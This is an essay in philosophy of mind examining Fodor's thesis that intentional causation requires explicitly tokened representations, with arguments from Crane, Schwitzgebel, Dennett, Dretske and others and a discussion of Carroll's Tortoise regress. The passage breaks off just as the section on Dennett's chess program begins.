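# Does Intentional Causation Require Explicitly Tokened Representations?

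## What Fodor claimed, and the terms needed to state it

A woman looks out of the window, comes to believe that it will rain, and takes an umbrella. Her belief explains why she takes it, and the explanation depends on the belief's content. If she had believed that the day would stay dry, she would have left the umbrella at home. Philosophers of mind disagree about what must exist inside her for such an explanation to be true. Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher, held in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that whenever the content of a belief or desire causes behaviour, some particular physical state inside the agent must carry that content. On his view, the rules by which the agent gets from one such state to the next need not be represented and may simply be part of how the agent works.

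The claim covers anything that has beliefs and desires. Philosophers first debated it using examples of people and a chess program. It is just as relevant to artificial neural networks, where training can produce a regularity that guides behaviour but exists only in the connection strengths between units.

### Beliefs that cause because of what they are about

*Propositional attitudes* are mental states that we report with a verb and a clause beginning with "that", such as believing, hoping or fearing that it will rain. The clause gives the state's *content*, which determines what would make a belief true, so the woman's belief is true if it rains. Desires are satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false, which is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* likens beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. Two people can have different attitudes with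 the same content. For example, the woman believes that it will rain, and her neighbour hopes that it will.

In everyday explanations, we ordinarily assume that the content of a mental state affects what the state causes. In *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Murat Aydede gives the example of John, who believes that all police officers are corrupt and then comes to believe that Smith's brother is a police officer. These two beliefs lead him to believe that Smith's brother is corrupt, but not that Mary is corrupt or that two plus two is four, and we don't ordinarily think this is an accident.

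Fodor stated the pattern behind explanations of action roughly as follows: if someone wants P, believes that she won't get P unless Q, and believes that Q is in her power, then, other things being equal, she tries to bring Q about. If P is "I stay dry" and Q is "I take an umbrella", the generalisation predicts that the woman will try to take an umbrella. It holds for any agent and any P and Q, as long as the same contents appear in the right places. If the woman wants to stay dry and believes that she won't catch the bus unless she runs, her desire and her belief don't share a P, so the generalisation predicts nothing.

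*Intentional causation* occurs when an attitude causes behaviour in virtue of its content. This excludes effects of a belief that don't depend on what is believed. For example, whatever state of the woman's brain realises her belief uses a little energy, and it would presumably use about as much if she believed something else. Fodor wanted the content and the causal powers to belong to the same state. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father is true or false depending on what Claudius did, and that same belief makes Hamlet treat Gertrude badly.

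### The representational theory of mind

Fodor explains how one state can have both with the *representational theory of mind*, which he put as two claims. They rest on the distinction between types and tokens. The word "rain" printed twice on a page is one type with two tokens. A mental representation is likewise a type, an item that has a meaning or a truth-condition and can occur many times. Its tokens are its particular occurrences. Philosophers now generally assume that these tokens are neurological, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*.

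Fodor's first claim is that for any organism O and any attitude A toward a proposition P, there is a relation R and a mental representation M such that M means that P, and O has the attitude exactly when O stands in R to M. Believing that it will rain is then a matter of having a token inside one that means *it will rain*, and having it there in the way that makes it a belief. Fodor illustrated this with the "belief box", a picture he credited to Stephen Schiffer. An organism with the token in its belief box believes that it will rain, and one with a token of the same type in its hope box hopes that it will. The boxes stand for the different causal roles a token can have, rather than places in the head. Roughly, a token in the belief box serves as a premise in inference and combines with desires to produce action. Aydede describes the result as a relation among the believer, the proposition,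 and a symbol in the believer's head that expresses the proposition and can have effects. The older view included only the believer and the proposition.

The second claim is that mental processes are causal sequences of such tokenings. In Fodor's example, someone thinks "It's going to rain; so I'll go indoors". To a first approximation, a token meaning that it is going to rain causes, in a certain way, a token meaning that she will go indoors. For the woman at the window, the second token is about the umbrella instead.

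This needs an argument, even though it can look like a truism. In a 1980 paper, Fodor described the typical cognitive psychologist as reasoning that to think Marvin is melancholy is to represent Marvin as melancholy, and that surely nobody can do so without standing in some relation to a representation of Marvin. But as Gilbert Harman's example shows, people believe that 104 + 3 = 107 even if they have never thought about that sum. It seems right to say that they believe it implicitly, because things they believe more explicitly clearly imply it. So believing something does not entail having an explicit representation of it, and anyone who thinks a believer does have one needs a further argument.

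### Which attitudes need a token

Fodor agreed that his first claim was too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter. In a clear sense, most people believe this, but few have ever considered it, and it is implausible that a token with that meaning was in their belief boxes all along. The claim also fails in the other direction. While someone ties her shoes, her nervous system may work through many symbols for laces and finger movements that correspond to nothing she, as a person, believes or wants.

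Neither failure troubled Fodor much, and he explained why by comparing his theory with chemistry. Chemists say that water is H2O. The water in the Charles River is not pure H2O, and pure samples are rare in nature, but nobody counts this against the chemists, because they have independent grounds for saying which samples are pure. A theory of mind may likewise pick out its own core cases, provided it can say which they are. Fodor's core cases are those in which the attitude occurs as an episode in a mental process, meaning that the believing or wanting is a step towards a further thought or an action. The woman's belief about the rain is a core case, but the belief about Jupiter is not, at least until somebody raises the question. Then the person may consciously judge that there are no elephants there, the judgement can affect what she says or does next, and a token has to exist.

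An inactive belief may still be stored in memory, unlike the one about Jupiter. Philosophers call a state *occurrent* when it is active in present processing and *standing* when it persists while inactive. Aydede contrasts the belief that there was a big surprise party for one's 24th birthday with the belief that lions do not eat with knives and forks. Both are standing beliefs most of the time. But the belief about the party is plausibly stored in memory, so a token of it exists throughout, whereas the belief about lions is tacit and presumably has no token until the subject comes up.

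Fodor's strict requirement applies to neither while it is idle, because he thought that only occurrent attitudes are actual causes. For merely dispositional beliefs, he required only a disposition to produce the token. He suggested that a person's dispositional beliefs might be whatever follows from her occurrent ones by principles of inference that she explicitly accepts. This is surely too generous. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel, a critic of such theories, points out that anyone who knows the trick of adding up the digits can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but few people believe it before they do the sum. Fodor did not need to be precise here, though, since on his view nothing causal depends on exactly which dispositional beliefs a person has.

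After settling on the core cases, Fodor stated the claim as a motto on page 25 of the book: "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation." The motto leaves out half of what he held, so the claim is better written as two clauses.

1. If the content of an attitude causes behaviour or further thought, the system contains an *explicit token* of that content, a particular physical state or event that itself carries it.
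2. The rules that take the system from one token to the next may have tokens of their own, but they need not.

Fodor also put the claim in computing terms, saying that the data structures have to be explicit but the program does not. He made this distinction in reply to Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that acts on a principle no part of it represents. He accepted that the requirement about data structures could refute his theory. If causally effective attitudes turned out to have contents that nothing in the system explicitly represents, he wrote, the representational theory would be "simply false".

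Schwitzgebel mainly objects to dividing beliefs into those that have their own tokens and those that do not. In his example, Cynthia believes that there is beer in her fridge. She also believes that the fridge door holds three or more bottles of Lucky Lager, that the kitchen has some cheap beer in it, and many similar things that vary by price, brand, number and container. Nine such variables with ten values each make a billion beliefs, and if even one in a hundred had its own token, Cynthia would need ten million tokens for this one minor set of facts. He concludes that people rarely believe something and also store a representation with exactly that content, although representationalists tend to talk as if this were the normal case.

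This does only limited damage to Fodor's view, because he never needed the core cases to be common. He compared them to pure water, knowing that pure water is rare. But he does need some definite belief to be among the steps that lead Cynthia to get up and walk to the fridge, and Schwitzgebel has a better objection to this requirement. On Fodor's view, there should be a fact about whether she acted on the belief that there is beer in the fridge or the belief that there is Lucky Lager in it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could realistically discover which. People might answer questions about beer and about Lucky Lager at different speeds, but the time they take to process the words could produce the same difference. His doubt seems right for evidence from answers and reaction times, but it has less force where an experimenter can change a system's internal states one at a time.

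### What "explicit" does not mean

In Fodor's sense, an explicit token can be unconscious, as he thought much of the mind's contents were. The symbols for finger movements in the shoe-tying story are explicit tokens, and nobody is aware of them. Perception is a less fanciful example. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the perceptual system infers the shapes, sizes and distances of things from the stimulation of the retina, by steps that no one can introspect. Fodor argued that the modern research that grew out of this idea presupposes mental representations. So even if the woman sincerely says that no thought crossed her mind as she picked up the umbrella, a token may have been there.

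Explicit tokens need not be verbal either. Fodor stated his first claim for any organism, whether or not it can talk. He believed in a mental language, called Mentalese, but it is not English or any other spoken language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Mentalese surely has no phonology and may have no morphology. A person's ability to put a content into words is at most evidence that she has a token of it.

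Fodor also held the stronger view that the tokens are built like sentences, which is a separate claim with its own arguments. According to this *language of thought hypothesis*, mental representations have parts that combine much as words do, so the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn appealed to what they called systematicity: a creature that can think one thought can also think others with related contents, as anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. They granted that connectionist models, which are networks of simple linked units, posit states that represent. But they said such models are not committed to representations with the structure of a language.

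A token such as a mental map could therefore satisfy the first clause without being anything like a sentence. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats navigate using mental maps of their surroundings, and a map has no obvious counterpart of "not" or "or". Fodor suggested in 1975 that image-like representations exist alongside sentence-like ones.

The two ideas are admittedly harder to separate in *Psychosemantics*, where Fodor introduces the representational theory by postulating a language of thought and explains how tokens come to have the right effects by appeal to their syntax. Someone who accepts the first clause but rejects a language of thought needs another explanation of why a token's content and causal powers correspond.

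### Representing a rule, executing it and conforming to it

The second clause depends on the difference between representing a rule and merely operating according to it. One example is the rule *on grey mornings, take an umbrella*. After getting soaked too often, the woman resolved to follow it. Each morning she looks at the sky, recalls her resolution and picks up the umbrella. The rule is a *represented rule* in her because it is the content of a token, and consulting that token is one of the steps that lead her to pick up the umbrella.

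Her husband has commuted for twenty years and recalls no such rule. He sees a grey sky and reaches for the stand. The rule correctly describes how he passes from one state to the next, but none of his states has the rule as its content, so it is an *executed rule*. (If he reaches for the stand because he takes the sky to be grey, the first clause still requires a token with that content.) Their daughter keeps a folding umbrella in her school bag all year, so she too leaves home with one every grey morning, though she isn't responding to the sky. Attributing *mere conformity* to someone means only that her behaviour fits the rule, whatever produces it.

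The daughter is easy to pick out on sunny mornings because she still has her umbrella, but the parents are harder to tell apart. Fodor cites the philosopher Robert Cummins's general point that whatever function a machine computes by following an explicit algorithm, some hard-wired machine could compute without one. Observing only their inputs and outputs will not distinguish the two machines.

Fodor's opponents had accused theorists like him of inferring "x represents the rule" from "x behaves as the rule prescribes". By that reasoning, the planets would represent Kepler's laws. Fodor replied that he did not need this inference. On his view, the ground for saying that something represents a rule is that a state with the rule as its content helped cause the behaviour, and no such state helped cause the planets' motion.

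The woman herself is a harder case than the planets. She surely believes that umbrellas keep off rain, and common sense would mention that belief in explaining why she took one. The thought may have occurred to her as a step in her reasoning, in which case it needs a token. Or she may have gone straight from *it will rain* to *I'll take the umbrella*, in which case Fodor can treat the fact about umbrellas as part of a rule she executes in making that transition. His choice between these should not depend on whether anyone finds a token. Otherwise nothing could count against the first clause, since he would relabel every content that acted without a token as a rule.

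Fodor's own test is whether the system consults the rule as a step in its operations. This test is not obviously independent of the question about tokens, because it is hard to see what a system could consult other than a token. The pattern with P and Q looks more promising as an independent test. If the woman believes that umbrellas keep off rain, her belief should combine with her other desires, so that she would also hold an umbrella over a sleeping child or a box of books she wanted to keep dry. If she only had a habit of picking up an umbrella when the sky is grey, she would not do this.

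## The argument that content can cause only through a token

Suppose the woman takes her umbrella one morning because she believes that it will rain in the afternoon, and the afternoon stays dry. The rain can't have caused her to take the umbrella, because it never fell. Whatever caused her to take it already existed that morning. Beliefs can be about things that are absent, in the future, or nonexistent, but a physical cause has to exist to have effects. Aydede illustrates the difference with two examples from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could sit in a tub only if there was one.

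So it is puzzling how the content of the woman's belief could affect what her hand does. Fodor thought that tokens, and only tokens, solved the puzzle.

### The argument in six steps

Fodor developed his reasoning over several works. It runs roughly like this:

1. An event causes what it does through its local physical properties, meaning those it has where and when it occurs.
2. The content of a belief or desire is not a local physical property.
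3. So content can affect behaviour only if some local property of the cause varies with it.
4. The form of a token is a local property that can vary with content.
5. Nothing else in the system could do this job.
6. So whenever the content of an attitude causes behaviour, a token with that content is among the causes.

Steps 3 and 6 are conclusions. The other four are premises, and some are much safer than others.

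Few people in this debate reject step 1. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, criticises Fodor on other points but also holds that immediate causes work through the intrinsic properties of things, roughly those they have regardless of their surroundings. The premise leaves room for sciences other than physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains that Fodor thought psychology has its own laws, which do not reduce to lower-level ones. He needed only the weaker claim that whenever one event causes another, some physical mechanism connects them.

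For step 2, philosophers usually cite a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On Twin Earth, the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Someone there could be internally identical to a person on Earth, yet have beliefs about XYZ rather than water. If so, content depends partly on a person's surroundings. Colin McGinn concluded that such twins have the same mental causal powers, since they have the same brain states and behave in the same way. *It Is What You Think* objects that McGinn assumes these powers depend on local neural structure, which his opponents deny. An opponent who replies that the twins behave differently, because one drinks water and the other drinks XYZ, would still have to explain how an arm comes to lift a glass, and facts about distant rivers don't help explain that movement.

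Crane finds the Twin Earth arguments unpersuasive, but step 2 doesn't depend on them. A thought can be about rain that never fell, which is enough to show that being about rain is not a property like mass or voltage.

Step 3 requires a stand-in for the content, which Crane calls a "causal surrogate". When the woman believes that it will rain, something in her must differ physically from how it would be if she believed that it would stay dry, and whatever moves her hand must be able to respond to the difference. The stand-in can't guarantee the content, as Brook and Stainton (1997) explain in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*. If content is partly a relation to outside things, and computational properties are wholly internal, then having the internal property is never sufficient for having the relation. Fodor recognized this too, joking in 1994 that one might as well expect a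 person's ears to ensure that she has siblings. He answered in *The Elm and the Expert* that content and computational properties need only correlate reliably in the actual world. Since there is no XYZ around here, a token that responds to the look and feel of water does in fact track water.

### An inference that runs on shape

The best case for step 4 is *modus ponens*, the inference from P and "if P then Q" to Q. Someone who believes that it will rain, and that if it rains the school match will be off, will usually come to believe that the match will be off. Her new belief must be true if the first two are. How could a physical system produce such a belief, given that neither truth nor meaning is a local physical property?

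Suppose the two beliefs are strings of marks, P and P → Q. The system then needs only one operation to infer Q. It finds a string containing an arrow, compares the marks to the left of the arrow with its other strings, and, if one matches, writes a copy of the marks on the right. A machine that could tell shapes apart could do this without any access to what P or the arrow means. But the operation never leads from truths to a falsehood, because in logic "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if P and "if P then Q" are both true, Q is true as well.

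Aydede points to two results which suggest that this holds for more than one rule. In 1930 Kurt Gödel proved that in first-order logic, which covers "all", "some", "not", "if" and so on, rules that depend only on the form of sentences are enough to derive every conclusion that validly follows. A few years later, Alan Turing showed that a very simple machine can carry out such rules. Together these results show that a physical device can manipulate symbols in ways that fit their meanings while responding only to their shapes.

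Fodor compared the token to a key. A key's geometry determines which locks it will open, and he suggested that a token's syntax, which he treated as a kind of abstract shape, might determine the token's causes and effects in much the same way. Hotel keys illustrate how content could make a difference through syntax. The hotel gives each guest a differently shaped key that opens that guest's room. Only the key's shape acts on the lock, but because different guests have different keys, whether a door opens depends on which guest is at it.

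This covers deduction but not practical reasoning, such as deciding to take an umbrella. Aydede only supposes that something similar will work for practical and inductive reasoning, and adds that showing this would be a major achievement.

Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, considers *modus ponens* a misleading model. He grants that if someone thinks that P, and that P entails Q, and has nothing else on her mind, then what her thoughts are about drives her to the conclusion. But he thinks such cases are the exception. When someone listens to a conversation, she is usually moved to act by what is new to her and matters to her plans. If she has already packed her umbrella after hearing a forecast of rain, a second forecast with the same meaning doesn't lead her to do anything.

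Bogdan's point does little to weaken step 6, which says only that a token is among the causes. Fodor's generalisations always hold "other things being equal", and they always involve desires as well as beliefs. But Bogdan's point does show a limit of the key comparison. Whether a piece of information is new depends on everything else the person remembers, so it can't be part of the shape of one token. Fodor came to see a closely related problem as very serious. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that the importance of a belief often depends on a person's whole system of beliefs, and that operations on the local form of tokens are badly suited to working out that importance. He still believed in the tokens, but he doubted that their local shapes could explain most of what people do with them.

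Crane raises a different difficulty, about what counts as form. Most intrinsic properties of a token in the brain, such as its chemical ones, are not syntactic. In his example, Alf believes that eggs are poisonous and that this is an egg, wants not to eat poisonous things, and so decides not to eat it. On Fodor's view, the syntactic properties of Alf's tokens are the intrinsic ones that enable them to produce this inference and his deliberate avoidance of the egg. But we have to mention content to say which properties those are. Crane argues that without content, nothing distinguishes syntax from other causal structure. Nobody thinks that the railway of south-east England has a syntax, for example, although its trains consist of engines and carriages that combine in permitted ways, and they interact according to a timetable.

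Crane was arguing against Stephen Stich, who wanted psychology to keep mental syntax and drop content, but Crane's point also affects Fodor's argument. If "form" means whichever intrinsic property allows content to have effects, then step 4 is hard to deny, but only because it claims very little. We can't identify the tokens by their form and then ask separately what they mean.

### Could a lasting structure do the same work?

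Step 5 is the most important premise, and the example of the lock shows what is wrong with it as it stands. The lengths of the pins inside the lock are just as local and physical as the shape of the key, and just as responsible for the door's opening, but the pins are there all the time. Perhaps a person's brain likewise contains lasting structures whose physical properties vary with what she believes, and which shape what she does without any further state that carries the content. Terence Horgan and John Tienson have called such content *morphological*.

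Imagine two machines that both go from P to Q. The first has the string P → Q in its memory and applies the operation described above. The second has no such string. Instead, a wire runs from its P-detector to the part that produces Q. If the wire had run to R, the machine would have gone from P to R. So the wire has a local property, where it ends, that varies with the conditional we would use to describe the machine. It meets every requirement that steps 1 to 3 set for a surrogate. How could Fodor show that a wire is not enough for someone's belief that if P then Q?

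A defender of the argument could appeal to timing. The woman picks up her umbrella at five past eight, and a structure that has been in her brain for years can't explain why she did it then. That seems right, but it only shows that some event occurred at that time. The event may have been her noticing the grey sky, which has a different content from the one whose causal role is in question. The long-standing structure could still be one of the causes, just as the oxygen already in a room helps cause a match to light, even though the striking explains why it lights at that moment.

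Aydede offers a more general reason why data structures must be explicit. The rules manipulate them, and nothing can manipulate a structure that isn't there. This is true of whatever the system manipulates, but it doesn't show that a given belief is among those things. The wire example is meant to locate the belief somewhere else.

I think the best reply is about flexibility.

Someone who believes that if it rains the match will be off can do much more than go from rain to no match. If she hears that the match is on, she can conclude that it won't rain. She can also doubt the conditional, tell her neighbour about it, or reason that if rain means no match, the pitch must drain badly. The wire does none of this. An engineer could add a separate connection for each ability, but a single stored item would better explain why they all disappear together when she changes her mind. Aydede makes a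 similar point about inference in general. Nobody seems able to infer A from "A and B" while being unable to infer C from "A and B and C", and a single operation that responds to form would explain why.

This is a good argument, but it supports less than step 5 claims. It is an inference to the best explanation, so it doesn't rule out other explanations. It favours a separable state that carries the content over a structure in which no separable part does, but it doesn't favour brief events over lasting structures, because a string in memory can also last for years. Even a single source for all these abilities might not be a token, and Martin Davies's causal common factors are one proposal of that kind.

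Fodor also required the token to be active when it has its effect, since he thought only occurrent attitudes are actual causes. This doesn't follow from step 1, because something can be a cause through its physical properties without changing at all, as the pins in the lock show.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

Fodor applied his strict requirement only to core cases, in which an attitude occurs as an episode in a mental process. He also said that mental processes are causal sequences of tokens. If the second statement is a definition, the requirement amounts to the trivial claim that whenever a token with a certain content occurs, a token with that content occurs.

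Fodor's comparison with chemistry suggests a solution. Chemists can check whether a sample of water is pure without assuming that water is H2O, for instance by measuring its boiling point. Fodor likewise needs a way to identify core cases that doesn't mention tokens. He could reasonably use three criteria. The belief should have made a difference on this occasion, so that the woman would have left the umbrella behind without it. It should combine with other desires to produce other actions. And if she learns that the belief is false, its various effects should stop together.

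If an attitude passes these tests, the claim that it has a token is risky, because it would be false if investigators could change the system's internal states one by one and found no change that removed or altered that attitude's effects in particular. A failed search would be weak evidence against the claim if the method was crude, as nearly all methods are for human brains, but strong evidence if the method was good enough.

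Fodor shouldn't save the claim by calling anything that varies with the belief a token, however much of the system it takes up. If the only thing that varies with the belief is the state of the whole brain, then that state also carries everything else the woman believes, so it is no longer a *particular* state with that content. The first clause of his claim would then mean only that people who believe different things differ physically somehow.

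### Laws about content, and the mechanisms under them

Fodor argued in "Making Mind Matter More" (1989) that content has effects, although the six steps can give the impression that only form does. He was responding to what he called epiphobia, the fear of becoming an epiphenomenalist, someone who thinks that mental properties have no effects. On his account, a property is causally responsible for an effect if a causal law covers the case in virtue of that property. If his generalisation about P and Q is such a law, then what people want and believe is causally responsible for what they try to do. Psychological laws have exceptions, but so do the laws of geology, and geologists still accept that rivers have effects.

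On this view, form belongs to the mechanism that implements the law. Fodor had already given an analogy in *Psychosemantics*. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children. We explain how this happens in terms of genes, without mentioning height, but that is no reason to deny the law.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are such laws. Stephen Schiffer argued in *Mind* in 1991 that there was no satisfactory account of what laws with an "other things being equal" clause amount to, and Fodor replied in the same issue. If Fodor was right about the laws, his account explains how content can matter. The account requires a mechanism of some sort, but it doesn't require the mechanism to have a separate part for each content. The height analogy even suggests otherwise, because thousands of genetic variants contribute to a person's height, most of them have tiny effects, and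 no single one stands for being tall. Fodor therefore needs step 5, or something like it, to get from laws about content to tokens.

### Four other accounts of how content matters

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a thermostat turns on a furnace, the triggering cause is the drop in room temperature, which explains why the furnace came on just then. The electrician who wired the thermostat to the furnace is a structuring cause, because her work explains why a drop in temperature turns on the furnace rather than, say, opening the garage door. Dretske thought that learning plays the same role as the electrician in animals and people. Learning gives an internal state control over some movement because of what the state indicates, so what it indicates explains why it now causes that movement.

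Dretske's theory still requires tokens, since an internal state with the right content has to trigger the movement. But it fits the woman's husband, who reaches for the umbrella stand by habit when he sees a grey sky. Seeing a grey sky came to make him reach because grey skies had been followed by rain. So a fact about rain shapes what he does, although nothing in him need now mean that grey skies bring rain. Fodor would count this as an executed rule, and there is no obvious reason why he shouldn't. He would also say that content is responsible for the present movement, not only for the learned connection behind it, because a law connects content and movement. Fodor's account handles new beliefs better. If the woman reads about a train strike tomorrow and books a taxi, no past learning connected that particular belief with taxis.

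Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed in 1990 that content explains behaviour the way a computer program explains what a machine does. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the flask cracks. A particular molecule hit the glass hard enough to start the crack. The water's temperature ensured that some molecule would hit the glass that hard, so it belongs in the explanation even though it didn't hit the glass itself. On their account, the woman's believing that it will rain similarly ensures that she is in some physical state that will produce the right behaviour. That state could differ from day to day, and its form need not be unique to this belief.

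The weakness of this account is that it does not explain why a belief about rain "ensures" that there is a state suited to producing rain-appropriate behaviour. Physicists can explain why a high temperature makes it nearly certain that some fast molecule will strike the glass. Fodor can explain the belief case if the belief consists in having a token with a suitable form and role. Jackson and Pettit leave the explanation open, so their account is compatible with tokens but does not support step 5. Fodor would also object to their treating higher-level properties as less than fully causal, since he thought that being covered by a law was enough to make a property causal.

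Daniel Dennett denied that beliefs need matching states in the head. His 1991 paper "Real Patterns" uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some clusters of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict what will happen with far less effort than someone who works out every cell. Dennett held that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a bit-by-bit list, and that beliefs are real patterns in what people do. He portrayed Fodor as also assuming that a similar pattern in the brain produces the one we see in behaviour.

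Fodor took the success of everyday psychology as evidence that it is true, and he thought this success would be mysterious if nothing inside people corresponded to it. Dennett has a fair answer, because the rule for single cells fully explains why predictions about gliders succeed. But a glider is a cluster of five cells in a definite place, which makes it more like a token than Dennett's beliefs are. Also, if the woman's belief is a pattern that includes her taking the umbrella, it is odd to say that the belief caused her to take it. Dennett's best option is probably to weaken step 1 and say that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Telling the woman a different forecast would change what she did. But the forecast has to change something in her, and Fodor was asking what it changes.

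On Schwitzgebel's own account, to believe that it will rain is, roughly, to have most of the dispositions we associate with that belief, such as saying that it will rain, taking precautions, and feeling surprised if the sky clears. On this view, attitudes are rather like personality traits. We can say that someone spoke up because she is bold without supposing there is a token of boldness in her head.

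Fodor's standard complaint about the behaviourists, who also explained the mind by dispositions, was that mental states have most of their effects by interacting with each other, and listing dispositions doesn't explain the interaction. A headache, for example, disposes someone to take aspirin only if she also wants to get rid of it and believes that aspirin will help. This complaint has less force against Schwitzgebel, because he includes feelings and patterns of thought among the dispositions and doesn't deny that something in the brain underlies them. But he denies that we should expect it to be a stored representation with just that content, so his disagreement with Fodor is again about step 5. The argument from flexibility gives Fodor some advantage here only if beliefs combine and change as neatly as he supposed.

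### Deriving tokens from the concept of thought

Fodor's own argument was empirical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his 1975 case as abductive, meaning that he argued from what the best science of the time seemed to require. *The Best Game in Town*, a recent defence of the language of thought, also relies on evidence from across the cognitive sciences. Some philosophers have argued for the stronger claim that anyone who thinks at all, or acts for reasons, must have structured tokens.

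A 1995 argument by Georges Rey concerns actions that come about in the wrong way. As Aydede reports, Rey uses Donald Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would free him. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They caused the movement and would have been a reason for it, but he didn't let go intentionally. Rey thinks that in the normal case, the properties that make an action or thought reasonable also bring it about. Since these are logical properties of the person's thoughts, he concludes that the thoughts must have a logical structure that has effects.

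The example shows that a belief and a desire can cause the behavior their contents make reasonable without the person acting for that reason. But the unnerved climber may well have had tokens of both, so having tokens can't be what distinguishes the normal case. The difference must lie in how the process that produced the behavior responded to them. It is also not clear that acting for a reason requires a token for every content that makes the action reasonable. The husband takes his umbrella intentionally, and doing so is reasonable because umbrellas keep off rain, but he may not be actively thinking that they do.

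Davies (1991) argues that to think that Alf is hairy, a person needs the concepts of Alf and of being hairy, and must be able to use them in other thoughts. She must also be ready to make certain inferences because of their form. If she infers "Alf is fat" from "Alf is hairy and Alf is fat", and makes many other inferences of the same pattern, then according to Davies this must not be a coincidence. One mechanism has to be responsible for the whole pattern, and it must respond to a property that all the premises share. This property is syntactic, so a thinker must have a language of thought.

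Davies was aware that this is a strange way to reach a conclusion about the inside of the head. His argument shows at most that if human brains lack such a mechanism, then people don't think, in his demanding sense of the word. Most people are more certain that they think than they are of any theory about what thinking requires, so if the mechanism turned out to be missing, they would probably reject the theory and go on saying that they think.

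In "The Commitment to LOT" (*Dialogue*, 2016), Víctor Verdejo argues that anyone who takes explanations by belief and desire to be literally true is already committed to a language of thought, including many philosophers who would not say so. He adds that this commitment is empirical and could turn out to be mistaken. This seems a better way to understand Davies and Rey as well. But Crane's point about causal surrogates limits even this commitment, because the need for a surrogate doesn't by itself show that the surrogate is a sentence. To show that, we also need the premises that thoughts have parts which recombine and that the surrogates have matching parts.

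## Test cases: the regress of rules and the chess program

The second clause of Fodor's claim allows a system to run on rules that have no tokens. A good argument supports the stronger claim that some of the rules can't operate through tokens. Philosophers usually trace this argument to Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in *Mind* in 1895. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), whose introduction to the dialogue has the same title, report that nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, though it is now a classic text in the philosophy of logic.

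Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a short proof. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z. Achilles gets him to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write C in his notebook, then asks why he must accept Z now. Achilles then needs another premise, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count, he has reached a thousand and one steps and has several million to go.

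The Tortoise accepts every premise but never reaches the conclusion, because he treats each rule for drawing it as another premise to write down.

### A machine with nothing but sentences

A machine can get stuck in the same way. The inference machine holds the strings P and P → Q and writes Q by matching marks. Its one operation is the *rule of detachment*, also called *modus ponens*. Without that operation, the machine still holds both premises in memory but never writes Q.

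Suppose an engineer tries to repair it by storing the missing rule as a sentence:

- R1: If P and P → Q are both in memory, write Q.

The condition in R1 is met. But something has to check that it is met and then do what the rest of the sentence says, and the engineer removed the only part that could do this. So she stores another sentence:

- R2: If P, P → Q and R1 are all in memory, write Q.

R2 needs the same repair that R1 did. After n such repairs, the memory holds n + 2 strings, and none of them is Q. Storing a general rule, such as "from any X and X → Y, write Y", wouldn't help. To use that rule, the machine would have to match P to X and Q to Y and then act on the result, so it would need more machinery than before. If the engineer restores the original operation, the machine writes Q in one step and doesn't need the extra sentences.

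The repairs fail because meaning *write Q* isn't enough to give R1 the power to write Q, as Fodor's argument from principle already implied. Fodor compared a computer whose principles are only written down inside it to a blackboard with the same principles on it, since the computer would do nothing when someone switched it on.

So a system must run on at least one executed rule, a rule that works without the system consulting a token of it. Aydede presents this as a fact about what the laws of nature permit, but it may hold whatever those laws are. Even a magic notebook in which written instructions come true would be executing a rule of its own, that whatever anyone writes in it happens, and its magic would not come from having that rule written on the first page.

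But the regress shows only that a system must execute some rule without representing it, not which rule. An engineer could build a machine that holds the rule of detachment in memory and consults it at every inference. The machine would need some more basic operation, perhaps *find an instruction whose condition is met and carry it out*, which it would execute without representing. Although this operation closely resembles detachment, with actions in place of conclusions, the regress would still end, and detachment would be a represented rule.

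Carroll's dialogue therefore doesn't show that people lack a token of *modus ponens*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that typical thinkers don't consult inference rules when they reason deductively. That is probably right, but the claim needs evidence about how people reason. A student in her first week of a logic course may well look up the rule before each step. A system can also store a rule but execute it without consulting the stored copy, as her teacher does.

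Fodor was cautious about crediting Carroll with this point, and wrote that people sometimes read it "in (or into)" the dialogue. The Tortoise asks why he *must* accept Z, which sounds more like a request for a justification than for a mechanism. A machine that writes Q because of how an engineer wired it has not been given a reason to believe Q. Hardware ends the regress of causes, which is all Fodor needs, even if a regress of reasons remains.

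The Tortoise's regress shows that a system must have some built-in rules that it executes without explicitly tokening them. It doesn't show that the system must have any explicit tokens, so many more principles could be built in, including some that we would naturally describe as the system's beliefs. Daniel Dennett thought he had found an example in a chess program.

### The program that brought its queen out

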